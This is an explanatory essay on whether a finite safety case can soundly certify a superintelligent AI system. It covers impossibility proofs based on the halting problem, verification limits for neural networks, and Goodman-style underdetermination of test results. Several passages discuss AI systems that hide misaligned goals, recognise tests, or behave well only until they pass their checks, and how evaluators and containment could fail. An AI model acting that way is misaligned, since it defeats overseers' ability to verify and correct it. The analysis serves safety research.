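# Can a finite safety case be sound for a superintelligent system? The formal argument and its critics

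## What a safety case claims and the argument that it cannot be sound

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants and aircraft for decades, and AI developers and government institutes have recently begun to write them for the most capable AI models. A safety case is finite, but its main claim covers everything the system might do once people use it. Several researchers have concluded, partly by mathematical proof, that no finite body of evidence can certify a sufficiently general AI system. A superintelligent system is one that exceeds the best human experts across nearly all intellectual work. The problem looks worst for such a system because it is more capable than its evaluator, meaning the people, tools and weaker AI systems that together judge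 the safety case.

### What goes into a safety case

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date the first formal safety cases to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. The practice later spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. They quote an older definition that ties the safety claim to "a given application in a given operating environment", so a case for one use does not support another. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both mention safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made them a research agenda in 2024. Feakins and colleagues think AI safety cases have lost part of the original practice. In aerospace, they point out, a system is safe to fly because of decisions its makers took throughout its development, and tests are one part of that record. AI safety cases have mostly been written after the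 model exists, to justify its release.

A safety case is usually built from claims, evidence, and arguments that connect them. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, work through a hypothetical case that an AI system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. One of its claims is that detecting a new type of attack and taking the AI offline would take at most seven days. Three sub-claims support it, about monitoring for incidents, revising the safety case, and carrying out an emergency shutdown. They don't entail the seven-day limit without a side-claim that the three activities follow one another without delay. Writing the side-claim down makes it easier for reviewers to challenge. The shutdown sub-claim rests on a successful test of the emergency protocol and on another side-claim, that the test resembled real conditions. Evidence that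 staff will not follow the protocol under pressure casts doubt on this sub-claim. Safety engineers call such a doubt a defeater. Other defeaters challenge the quality of the evidence or the inference from the evidence to the claim.

A whole safety case for an AI system has the same shape on a larger scale. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, define one as a rationale that the probability of a catastrophe stays below a threshold (their example is 0.1%) in a particular deployment setting and over a particular period. They sort the supporting arguments into four kinds:

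- inability: the system could not cause the catastrophe in any realistic setting
- control: it could not do so given the safeguards around it
- trustworthiness: it could, but it would not
- deference: credible AI advisers judge it safe

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down this list as systems grow more powerful. A safety case for a superintelligent system would presumably rely on arguments near the bottom. None of the example arguments they rated got full marks on all three of practicality, strength and scalability.

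Stating the use and the setting is hard even for existing models. Google DeepMind published a case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It argued that such harm would require both stealth at the level of top humans and situational awareness, roughly a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, and that the model falls short on at least one. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the published case left "severe harm" undefined, and "internal deployment" could have meant a few teams or the whole of Google, with about 185,000 employees. The reviewers also wanted the case to state what observed behaviour would invalidate it, since DeepMind is actively building some of the abilities whose absence the argument relies on.

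### Two meanings of "sound"

Much of the disagreement over whether a safety case can be sound comes from two fields using the word differently.

Computer scientists apply it to a checker, a fixed procedure that takes a system and answers "certified" or "not certified". A checker is sound if it never certifies an unsafe system, complete if it certifies every safe one, and tractable if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the system. Writing V(s) for the checker's answer on a system s:

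- soundness: if V(s) = certified, then s is safe
- completeness: if s is safe, then V(s) = certified

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, defines these terms in almost the same way. Each system has an alignment score between 0 and 1, and counts as aligned if its score is at least 1 − δ, for a stated tolerance δ. The tolerance applies only to the system's behaviour, and a sound checker may never certify a system that falls outside it. Each property is easy to achieve alone. For example, a checker that refuses every system is sound, and one that accepts every system is complete. Agarwal argues that no checker can have all three properties over an open-ended domain, although it can have any two.

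Safety engineers apply "sound" to a single argument. Barrett and colleagues take their standard from natural language deductivism, which treats an informal argument as an approximation to a deductively valid proof. By this standard, a case is sound when all its deductive steps are logically valid and all its inductive steps pass a preset threshold of probability or credibility. In the seven-day example, the step from the sub-claims and side-claim to the seven days is deductive. The step from a successful test to a working shutdown protocol is inductive, and if the evidence is weighty enough, the engineer treats the sub-claim as true. *Assessing Confidence in Assurance 2.0*, which sets out the method Barrett and colleagues apply, makes soundness a yes-or-no measurement and treats residual doubts separately. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proposes a statistical sense,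 in which a case is unsound if its stated confidence is higher than the computable ceiling on its evidence allows.

The soundness of an argument and the soundness of its checker are separate properties. An argument can pass the engineer's threshold at every inductive step and still have a false conclusion, and a computer scientist would call a review process that accepted it an unsound checker. Conversely, a proof that no checker is both sound and complete doesn't rule out a sound safety case for a particular system, because completeness concerns all systems. Concluding that no safety case can be sound takes further premises. For example, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, points out that a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is quite predictable. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe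 program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves a result of this type and states that it applies to the worst case. A gatekeeper can still keep a checkable list that contains everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse.

### The argument in five premises

No single paper appears to state those premises together. Reconstructed from several, the argument runs:

1. Open domain: the safety claim covers an unbounded range of situations.
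2. Finite record: all the evidence in a safety case is a finite record.
3. Indistinguishability: for any such record, some unsafe system would have produced the same one.
4. Capability gap: evaluators weaker than the system cannot rule out those unsafe alternatives by other means.
5. Certainty: a safety case is sound only if it rules out every unsafe alternative.

Therefore no safety case for a superintelligent system is sound.

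The argument is valid. The evidence in any safety case for a superintelligent system is a finite record, and an unsafe system would have produced the same record. The evaluator has no other way to rule out that system, so the case fails the certainty standard. These steps don't use the open-domain premise, but it makes indistinguishability plausible, because tests that covered every situation would leave an unsafe system nowhere to misbehave. A weaker premise, that there are too many possible inputs to test, would also make it plausible. A language model with a fixed context window (the limit on how much text it can take in at once) has only finitely many possible inputs, yet nobody could test more than a tiny fraction of them.

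Agarwal comes closest to stating the open domain, the finite record and indistinguishability together. Agarwal assumes that for any finite set of inputs, there are two systems, one aligned and one not, that agree on every input in the set. The reason is that if finite tests could settle whether a system is aligned, alignment would amount to passing those tests. The argument against safety cases needs a stronger form of indistinguishability: for every record, including that of the system being assessed, some unsafe system would produce the same record. This is easy to defend if the record covers only test behaviour, because one can copy the system and add an instruction to do harm on an input that no test included. But the copy has different code, so its record would differ if the evaluator can read the code.

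What a finite record can establish therefore depends on what it contains. Pérez-Acle lets the gatekeeper read the code and take unlimited time, and still proves that no finite set of machine-checkable rules can clear all the programs that never perform a forbidden action and only those. Watching a program reveals a violation when it happens, but a thousand steps without one don't prove that the next step will be safe. The code determines what the program will do, so the gatekeeper has enough information but lacks a general method for working out the program's behavior from it. Access to the code thus weakens the case for indistinguishability and makes the argument rely more on the capability gap.

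Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, argues formally from the capability gap that a model that draws every distinction its evaluator draws, and some more, can answer as though it drew only the evaluator's, and that no behavioural test the evaluator can grade will reveal the difference. The inability arguments that Clymer and colleagues describe face a practical version of this problem, since they require a red team (testers who play the attacker) that can compete with the AI at finding ways to cause harm. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that any supervisor adequate to audit a general AI is itself a general AI, and so would need auditing too. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, share the worry about human judges but are more hopeful,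 and propose a debate in which another superhuman system points out the flaws in the first one's outputs.

Most safety engineers would reject the certainty premise. Gumbau Mezquita proves limits on certifying safety "infallibly", whereas Clymer and colleagues ask for a low enough probability of catastrophe. Engineering standards also grade the assurance they require. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) cites a scale of safety integrity that runs from 1 to 4 and a scale of design assurance that runs from E up to A. Even the field's most demanding ideal, an "indefeasible" justification, requires only that no *credible* doubt remains that could change the decision. An unsafe double that is merely conceivable doesn't raise a credible doubt, so a defender of the argument would have to show that the double is likely enough to matter. This may not be very hard to show if the system could recognise a test and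 behave accordingly.

Each of the main replies gives up one premise. None of them gives up the finite record.

| Reply | Premise it denies | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted deployment | Open domain | The claim covers only limited tasks, inputs, tools, duration or stakes |
| Access to the system's internals | Indistinguishability | The record includes code, weights or internal activity, where safe and unsafe systems may differ |
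| Decomposition | Capability gap | The evaluator judges smaller claims within its reach |
| Probabilistic standard | Certainty | Unsafe alternatives may remain if they are improbable enough |

In the setting of *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), no procedure can correctly judge every system's unbounded future, but simulation can check any fixed finite horizon. However, Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right about behaviour within a time limit must use essentially all of that time on some programs. Restricting deployment must therefore shrink the domain to one the evaluator can cover, since a finite domain can still be too large.

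Access to a system's internals helps an evaluator only if the available instruments can distinguish the internal states that matter. Mahran argues that a probe that gives the same reading for two representations cannot prove that one of them is absent. Verifying agents separately has a different weakness. Franco and Gershenson (2026) argue in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that agents that are provably safe alone can still behave unsafely as a group.

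The probabilistic standard can require higher confidence in each component of a safety case than in its overall claim. Barrett and colleagues took a seven-component fragment of their cyberattack case and found that 95% confidence in its overall claim required 99.3% confidence in each component (0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.952). They assumed that the components were independent and all necessary, and they allow that a case with several separate arguments for the same claim might do better. In an interview study they cite, 13 of 19 practitioners viewed quantitative confidence methods negatively and one viewed them positively. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, have since proposed a new method that uses the way a case breaks its claims into parts.

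Researchers mean different things when they call certification impossible. Brcic and Yampolskiy's *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) sorts some forty results into five classes by mechanism. Deduction results concern questions that no reasoning procedure answers correctly in every case, such as whether a given program ever stops (the halting problem). Indistinguishability results arise where the data have lost information about their source, so more data of the same kind would not help. Induction results arise because finite experience fits many models of the world, perhaps infinitely many. Trade-off results rule out having several desirable properties at once, as Arrow's theorem does for voting rules. Intractability results show that finding an answer takes too much time or memory to be practical. A result in one class doesn't carry over to another. Franco and Gershenson, for instance,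 prove that agent safety is undecidable in general, but that limits on context, values and running time make it decidable, though still intractable. Brcic and Yampolskiy take the deduction results to rule out only a 100% guarantee of security, which defeats a safety case only if the certainty premise holds.

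## Proofs that no checker can decide safety for every program

An evaluator who can read a program's code still has to work out what the program will do. In the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church separately proved that no general method can determine from a program's code even whether the program will ever stop. Many of the proofs that nobody can certify an AI system as safe build on this result. Most of them are correct, but they are about checking all programs, not the single system that a safety case covers.

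### From halting to harm

The halting problem is the question of whether a given program, started on a given input, eventually stops or runs forever. Many cases are easy, but no single procedure gets all of them right. If someone had such a procedure, D, a programmer could use it to write a program G that takes the code of any program and asks D whether that program would stop when given its own code. G then runs forever if D predicts "stops", and stops if D predicts "runs forever". When G is given its own code, it does the opposite of what D predicts, so D is wrong about G. Running a program can still confirm that it stops, but no amount of waiting can confirm that it will run forever.

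In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every non-trivial property of a program's behaviour, meaning any that some programs have and others lack. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) lists simple-looking examples, such as whether two programs stop on exactly the same inputs, or whether a program accepts just one input, as a password checker should. Rice's theorem covers only behaviour. A procedure can easily decide whether a program's text contains an instruction to delete files, but no procedure can decide for every program whether that instruction will ever run.

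Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to harm. They start from a best case in which someone has written a perfectly reliable set of control strategies in a precise programming language. They then ask whether there could be a function Harm(R, D) that always answers correctly whether running program R on input D will harm humans. The proof that there can't be one goes as follows:

1. Take any program T and any input I.
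2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I in isolation and, if that run ever ends, executes a routine that harms humans and takes finite time.
3. The isolated run harms nobody, so HaltHarm does harm exactly when T halts on I.
4. Apply Harm to HaltHarm. The answer reveals whether T halts on I.
5. This works for every T and I, so Harm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Applying this result to superintelligence requires a further assumption. The machine's program must be able to simulate any other program, and its input, the state of the world, must be able to contain any program to simulate. The paper concludes that containment is incomputable, where containment means a strategy that stops the machine when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. In the terms used for checkers, such a strategy must be both sound and complete, so one that prevents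 harm by blocking too much does not count.

### What finite evidence can confirm

Pérez-Acle starts from the same construction and requires a certificate for every verdict. A certificate is a finite piece of evidence that a procedure can check in finite time, though finding one may take forever. For example, the certificate for a program that performs a forbidden action is the number of steps after which it does so, and the procedure checks it by running the program for that many steps.

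Every violation of "never do X" has a certificate of this kind, but no scheme of certificates can cover all the compliant programs and no others. If one did, it would cover every version of HaltHarm whose inner computation T never halts. To find out whether T halts, one could then run T while searching for a certificate that HaltHarm is safe. Eventually either T would halt or the search would find a certificate, and this would solve the halting problem.

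Other rules are harder to check because, in general, neither compliance nor violation has certificates. One is confidentiality, which Pérez-Acle defines as publishing the same output whatever the value of a secret bit. Two outputs that agree so far may differ later, and an output that has stopped looks the same as one that is slow. Another is responsiveness, the rule that every request eventually gets an answer. An evaluator can confirm compliance with a rule about visible behaviour only if compliance always shows up in some finite record that nothing the program does later can undo, and if those records can be listed mechanically. The rule "publishes a signed attestation before acting" meets these conditions, but the main claim of a safety case, that the system will not cause some harm, usually doesn't.

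A short program illustrates the difficulty. It goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and the conjecture was still open when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026. The program passed all tests of up to a million steps, and no counterexample exists below 4 × 10^18. The code is easy to understand, but showing that it is safe requires a proof about numbers, which the theorem does not rule out finding. Long-standing problems do get solved. According to Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, OpenAI's AI needed less than a week to solve the Navier-Stokes problem, which mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

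Pérez-Acle also shows that for any sound rulebook whose verifier is n bits long, there is a safe program of about n bits that the rulebook never certifies. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety under that rulebook and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. A sound rulebook can't contain such a certificate, because the program would then perform the forbidden action and the certificate would be false. So the search never ends, and the program never performs the action. For four simple certifiers of 64 to 409 characters, the construction added a wrapper of about 940 characters.

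This is less damaging than it looks, because no particular safe program has to stay uncertified forever. Anyone who accepts that the rulebook is sound can follow the argument just given, conclude that the program is safe, and add that reasoning to the rulebook so that it certifies the program. Each enlarged rulebook would still miss a different safe program.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) reaches a similar-sounding conclusion with a different argument. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. A million zeros have low complexity, while a million coin flips almost certainly have high complexity. Hasan encodes a single interaction (the input, the system's output and the policy the output must satisfy) as a string x. The theorem is that for any sound formal theory, once n is large enough,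 the theory proves no statement of the form "x complies with the policy and K(x) > n". If it did, a program could search through the theory's proofs until it found such a statement and then print x. The program would need only a fixed-length description of the theory and the number n, which takes roughly log n bits. For large n, the program would therefore be shorter than n bits, contradicting K(x) > n.

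Hasan's proof works, but it doesn't depend on the policy. Gregory Chaitin had already shown in 1974 that a formal theory can't prove that particular strings have very high complexity, and adding "x complies" to an unprovable statement leaves it unprovable. Hasan's further conclusion, that no fixed verifier can certify all the compliant interactions above a given complexity, does not follow. For example, if the policy is that a car's chosen speed must stay below 50 km/h, a checker only has to compare two numbers, however complicated the scene in front of the car. Hasan's remedy is to attach a proof of compliance to each output. This wouldn't help even if the conclusion were true, because Hasan already defines certification as the existence of a proof that the checker accepts. Pérez-Acle's bound is the reliable result on how much a verifier must miss.

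Proofs about single outputs are feasible for large models but computationally demanding. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a prototype that attaches a cryptographic proof to a model's reply, so that the recipient can check which model wrote it. Checking the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes about 17 seconds, and producing proofs takes roughly 72 times as much computation per GPU as ordinary use. The proof establishes which computation took place, so a harmful reply would come with an equally valid proof.

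### Time limits and lists of approved programs

Real programs run under time limits, and a time limit makes all these questions decidable. A checker can run a program for T steps and see whether it performs the forbidden action. Pérez-Acle proves that no always-correct checker can be much faster than this on every program. The proof uses a program that runs the checker on the program's own code, performs the forbidden action if the verdict is "permitted", and otherwise does nothing. If the checker finishes early enough for the program to act within T steps, its verdict is wrong. An always-correct checker must therefore spend about T steps on this program, even though the program's length grows only with the number of digits in T.

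A limit on memory has a similar effect. A program with m bits of memory has at most 2^m different states, so if it hasn't acted after 2^m steps, it has repeated a state and will never act. Deciding the question can still take on the order of 2^m steps. The checker also needs more than about m bits of memory, minus an allowance for the length of its own code. Of these theorems, this one comes closest to the capability-gap premise, because it shows that an always-correct checker can't be much smaller than the programs it judges. But size here means bits of memory, and the theorem doesn't apply to a checker that may refuse to answer.

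Gatekeeping is possible only because a gatekeeper can refuse to answer. Obligatory programs are those it must let through, and permitted programs are the wider set it may let through. Pérez-Acle's admission theorem says that a gatekeeper can meet all its obligations, admit nothing forbidden and always reach a verdict exactly when some decidable set contains all the obligatory programs and only permitted ones. If the gatekeeper may keep some programs waiting forever, the set doesn't have to be decidable, as long as all its members have certificates. The impossibility results apply when every permitted program is obligatory. But a developer who wants to release one system needs only that system to be in the approved set, however many other safe systems are left out.

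The Linux kernel has a gatekeeper of this kind, the eBPF verifier, which admits only extension programs it can prove safe. Such caution can exclude safe programs too. When Pérez-Acle classified every small finite model of a certain type, the crude rule "no forbidden action anywhere in the model" admitted 71.9% of the safe models with three states and 47.3% of those with five. A proof that a checking method is sound also doesn't cover errors in the software that implements it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that researchers using Anthropic's models found a new bug in the eBPF verifier.

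All these theorems describe worst cases, so Pérez-Acle ran simulations to see how often ordinary programs are hard to check. The largest used 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6% were unsafe. Running the longest programs for 8 steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, 16 steps missed 2.9%, and 32 steps missed 0.2%. A 128-step test caught every unsafe program of every length. In a separate run over all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions, methods that never certify an unsafe program certified 98.2% of the programs as safe.

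Confidentiality was the exception. The test for it wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of compliant programs, depending on program length, and making the test longer did not eliminate these errors. At the two longest test lengths, every wrongly rejected program that Pérez-Acle examined published the same endless sequence whatever the secret was, but at a speed that depended on the secret.

The results were very different for programs written to defeat a particular checker. Of eight checkers, only the one that used its whole time budget correctly classified the program written to defeat it. Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction arises with adversarial programs rather than typical ones.

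This is only partly reassuring for a superintelligent system, which will not be a short program chosen at random on a toy machine. Many safety cases are motivated by the fear that a system will behave well only until it has passed its checks. Such a system resembles the adversary in the proof more than it resembles a random program. However, the adversary contains a full copy of the checker and has time to run it, which may not be true of a real system.

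### Hardness results for neural networks

Undecidability requires programs with no bound on their memory or running time. Agarwal notes that language models with fixed context windows and finite numerical precision don't meet this condition, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply to them. The obstacle to checking these models is the amount of computation required.

The classic result is in *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which proves that verifying even simple properties of networks built from rectified linear units is NP-complete. Unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe, no algorithm can handle every case in polynomial time. A rectified linear unit has two states: it passes on a positive number unchanged or turns a negative one into zero. Once every unit's state is fixed, the network is a linear function and easy to analyse, but a network with n units has up to 2^n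 combinations of states.

The paper that established the worst case also introduced a solver, which produced sound proofs of several properties of 45 real networks. The networks, each with 300 units, came from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One property was that a network will always report "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away. The solver succeeded because it could ignore many of the units during the search.

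Violations are still easier to prove than compliance in these finite systems. An input on which a network misbehaves is a short proof of violation, because one run confirms it. As far as anyone knows, compliance has no short proof in general. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) therefore classes safety verification as coNP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems where a "no" has a short proof but a "yes" may not.

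Most large language models are transformers, and for these the theoretical results are worse. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) analysed a simplified type of transformer in which each attention step selects exactly one earlier or later position. They asked whether a given transformer accepts any input at all, which is equivalent to asking a question like "can anything trigger this behaviour?" The problem is EXPSPACE-complete, so in the worst case the memory needed to solve it grows exponentially with the size of the transformer. This is because a small transformer can implement an enormous counter. The shortest input it accepts can be at least 2^(2^n) symbols long, while the size of the transformer grows only polynomially in n. For n = 10, that is more than 10^300 symbols.

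No deployed model will receive an input of that length, so the theorem has little bearing on models with a fixed context window. Bergsträßer and colleagues point out that their proof depends on transformers that can encode large counters, and they suggest looking for types that can't. They also cite a 2026 proof by Sälzer and colleagues that verification becomes undecidable for some more realistic kinds of attention if numerical precision is unlimited. More important for safety cases, they report that tools for verifying feedforward networks have improved substantially over a decade, while transformers remain "largely out of reach".

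Agarwal's Theorem 1 states that a checker which is both sound and complete can't be tractable. For feedforward networks, this follows from the hardness proof of Katz and colleagues, assuming P ≠ NP. For architectures that can simulate any program, it follows from Rice's theorem. Agarwal claims this for every non-trivial alignment property, which is right for architectures that can simulate any program but too strong for feedforward networks. For example, whether a feedforward network gives a positive output on one named input is a non-trivial property, but it can be checked by running the network once. Hardness for these networks therefore depends on which property the safety case needs.

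### One program instead of every program

These theorems show that every checker has some program that it misjudges, fails to certify or takes too long to check. A safety case instead needs a proof about one given system that the evaluator can check. CSER, a Cambridge centre, made this its main objection when it replied to Alfonseca and colleagues in February 2021. It pointed out that Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Engineers routinely predict some of the consequences of running a specific piece of code, and they can write the code to make prediction easier.

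Alfonseca and colleagues considered and rejected restricting the class of programs. They argue that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those in train scheduling, while a superintelligent machine would take in the state of the world and work on problems like epidemics and climate change. CSER answers that developers could build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines, since the problems people want solved are not arbitrary. A person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program, but nobody concludes from this that people are unpredictable in principle.

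The point about subroutines is less convincing now that AI agents routinely write and run programs, which is the situation Pérez-Acle set out to model. But the ability to run any program doesn't establish Alfonseca and colleagues' conclusion either. If a machine will run whatever program it receives, including harmful ones, the evaluator can immediately conclude that it is unsafe on some inputs. No procedure can sort all possible inputs into harmful and harmless, but a developer can avoid that task by imposing time limits, blocking the dangerous actions themselves or admitting only programs from an approved set.

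Großmann (2026) is pessimistic about alignment in general but reads the hardness results in much the same way in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. On this reading, the results make it unlikely that a general procedure will ever certify alignment across open-ended deployment, but they don't imply that every restricted system is hard to verify. That seems right, and it leaves a gap in the argument against safety cases. Without a general method, someone has to find a proof for the system at hand, and they may fail, but these theorems don't rule out success.

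People have found such proofs for ordinary software. The best-known case is seL4, a small operating system kernel with a machine-checked proof that its code meets its specification. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C, or about 23 lines of proof per line of code. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes CompCert, a verified C compiler, as another early success on a realistic scale. Rice's theorem applies to the set of all kernels and the set of all compilers, but it did not prevent either of these proofs.

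AI has since made such proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a project with the verification company Theorem, and a Russian-language news article, РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, gives some of the details. Anthropic's model Claude turned existing tests, which feed programs large numbers of generated inputs, into mathematical specifications. It then wrote proofs that 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries would not crash under stated conditions. The proofs concern the compiled machine code, and a separate tool, Rocq, checked them. Claude also found bugs that testing had missed for years. Triggering one of them, in an image decoder, required an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory.

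The guarantees cover only the properties and inputs specified in each proof, under its stated assumptions. They apply only to single-threaded programs for one type of processor in a modelled version of Linux. Within those limits, they hold for every input, including those nobody tested.

The result holds even if an AI wrote the proofs. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model produces nonsense, because the proof checker will reject an invalid proof and the model can try again. The checker is a small program that people can verify separately. In principle, a superintelligent system could supply a proof about itself that no human could have found, and such a checker could still confirm it. People would have to make sure that the statement proved is the one they care about.

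### Why a trained network is harder to verify than a kernel

That last condition, an exact definition of safety, is the hardest to meet for a trained network. "This program never writes outside its own memory" can be defined exactly in terms of machine instructions, but "this system never helps anyone cause a catastrophe" can't, because harm depends on what people do with an output and on facts about the world that aren't in the code. Alfonseca and colleagues avoid the problem by putting an explicit harming routine into their programming language, and Pérez-Acle likewise treats the forbidden action as a specified event. Metz reports that even for conventional software someone must first write formal specifications, and that verified applications may still behave in ways their designers didn't anticipate.

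Yao argues from this that safe machine learning is impossible. Developers train networks for tasks whose rules they can't write down, and without the rules they can't say what a safe network would have to do in every case. This premise is largely right, but Yao goes too far in concluding that no system can be both an AI and safety-critical in the engineers' sense. The collision-avoidance networks are a counterexample. Nobody wrote down all the rules for steering an aircraft, but the researchers wrote down a few that any acceptable network must obey, using a handful of numbers about the speed, course and distance of two aircraft, and proved that the networks obey them. Partial specifications of this kind are possible wherever the inputs and the danger both have a simple numerical description. For an assistant that accepts any text and can operate a computer, they rarely do.

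A network also lacks the structure that makes proofs about code manageable. Programmers divide a kernel into functions, each with a purpose and with conditions that hold before and after it runs, and a proof can follow those divisions. Training adjusts a network's weights until its outputs score well, without creating parts that have stated purposes. Katz and colleagues considered manual reasoning about large networks impossible for this reason. Size adds to the difficulty, since their solver handled 300 units at a time, whereas Llama 4 Maverick, the model on which FlashProve's developers tested their prototype, has 400 billion parameters. No theorem rules out a sound proof of some useful property of such a model, but nobody has a method that comes close to finding one.

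Unlike a network, the software around it, such as a filter on its permissions or the sandbox it runs in, is ordinary code with a short specification. Engineers can verify this code without understanding the network's weights.

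## Proofs that a finite set of tests cannot settle behaviour elsewhere

Nobody can yet prove much about a large trained network, so developers mostly test it. They give it inputs, look at the outputs and draw conclusions about inputs they haven't tried. Philosophers have questioned that last step for almost three centuries, and several recent papers turn their doubts into formal arguments about AI. These arguments are correct on their central point, that for any practical set of tests, some possible system would pass them all and still misbehave on other inputs. How much this matters depends on how likely such a system is and on whether the evaluator can see anything besides outputs.

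### Rules that agree on every case so far

David Hume stated the problem in 1739. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* gives the example that bread has nourished people up to now, which seems to justify expecting the next loaf to do the same. This inference assumes that nature will keep following the same regularities, which isn't a truth of logic. The assumption's past success can't prove it either, because, as Skillful Reasoning's *Hume’s Problem of Induction* explains, arguing from past success is itself an induction and takes for granted what it is meant to prove.

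In 1955 the American philosopher Nelson Goodman found a further difficulty that remains even for people who trust induction. Suppose someone has examined 1,000 emeralds and all of them were green. Goodman invented the word "grue". The University of Notre Dame's *Goodman’s new riddle of induction* defines an object as grue if it is green and someone has observed it before now, or if it is blue and nobody has. All 1,000 emeralds are therefore grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two rules predict different colours for the next emerald. Philosophers call this underdetermination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) draws the lesson that people can learn by induction only if they have some way to tell predicates that carry over to new cases from those that don't.

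Whether "green" is a simpler idea than "grue" depends on vocabulary. People who had grown up with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" would have to mention a date to say that emeralds are green. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), Goodman concluded that people favour "green" only because it is entrenched in the way they classify things, which may be an accident of history.

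*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) compares describing the world in terms of grue to using a programming language that has no multiplication, only the function F(x, y) = 17x − y − x² + 2xy. The language would be a nuisance to use, but a programmer could recover multiplication from F in one line of arithmetic. So an odd choice of basic terms need not make ordinary rules much longer to state, and simplicity may be less arbitrary than it first looks, though the paper doesn't claim to solve the riddle.

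Someone testing an AI system faces Goodman's riddle. Until somebody tries a certain phrase, every passed test fits both the rule "never helps with a cyberattack" and the rule "never helps with a cyberattack unless the request contains that phrase". In *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, Scorzato (2025) takes the riddle to be about why scientists treat some models as legitimate options and ignore others that the data support equally well. A safety case must likewise justify ignoring the second rule, and the passed tests alone can't justify that.

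### Arvan's argument about language models

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, applied underdetermination to language models in a 2024 paper in *AI & Society* and in a shorter version for general readers, *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, in *Scientific American*. He compares two functions that a model might have learned: to tell humans the truth, or to tell them the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026 and then lie. All data from before that moment fit both functions. (The date has passed, but any later one would work.) No language model has had power over humanity, so no test has shown what one would do with it. Arvan thinks that studying a model's internals doesn't help, because researchers would still be generalising from a tiny subset of the situations the model could face.

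The journal article goes further, arguing that for every aligned function that fits the evidence, infinitely many misaligned ones fit it too. It concludes that misalignment is vastly more probable than alignment, no matter how much evidence there is.

Arvan is right that these alternatives exist, but counting them doesn't give their probability. Suppose a system has twenty untested inputs and could be safe or unsafe on each. Then 2^20 rules, about a million, fit the test record, and only one of them is safe on all twenty inputs. If all the rules are equally likely, the chance that the system is safe is about one in a million, whatever the tests showed. But the same weighting would give the next loaf of bread only a 50% chance of nourishing anyone, however many loaves have done so before. Brcic and Yampolskiy connect Hume and Goodman to the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that all learning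 methods do equally well on average if every possible problem is equally likely. They add that this no longer holds when the problem has more structure.

Trained networks have more structure than arbitrary functions that fit the data. A language model trained to follow instructions in English will often follow them in other languages too, which would be very unlikely if training picked at random among all such functions. This makes equal weighting the wrong starting point, although it doesn't rule out a hidden exception. Infinite counts are also a poor guide because infinitely many of the alternatives are harmless. For every function that outputs lies from a certain date, there is another that outputs truthful but more polite answers from that date.

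Arvan has a better argument than the count. Hiding misaligned goals is often a good way to achieve them, so a capable model with such goals would have a reason to behave well during tests. This makes one grue-like hypothesis worth taking seriously, unlike the countless others that differ only in an arbitrary date. But the argument depends on what training produces and what capable models do, so evidence can count for or against it. Arvan's own remedy, in the Scientific American article, is to treat AI as societies treat people, with police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad. If finite evidence could never support a prediction about a system's future conduct, it couldn't support the prediction that deterrence will work.

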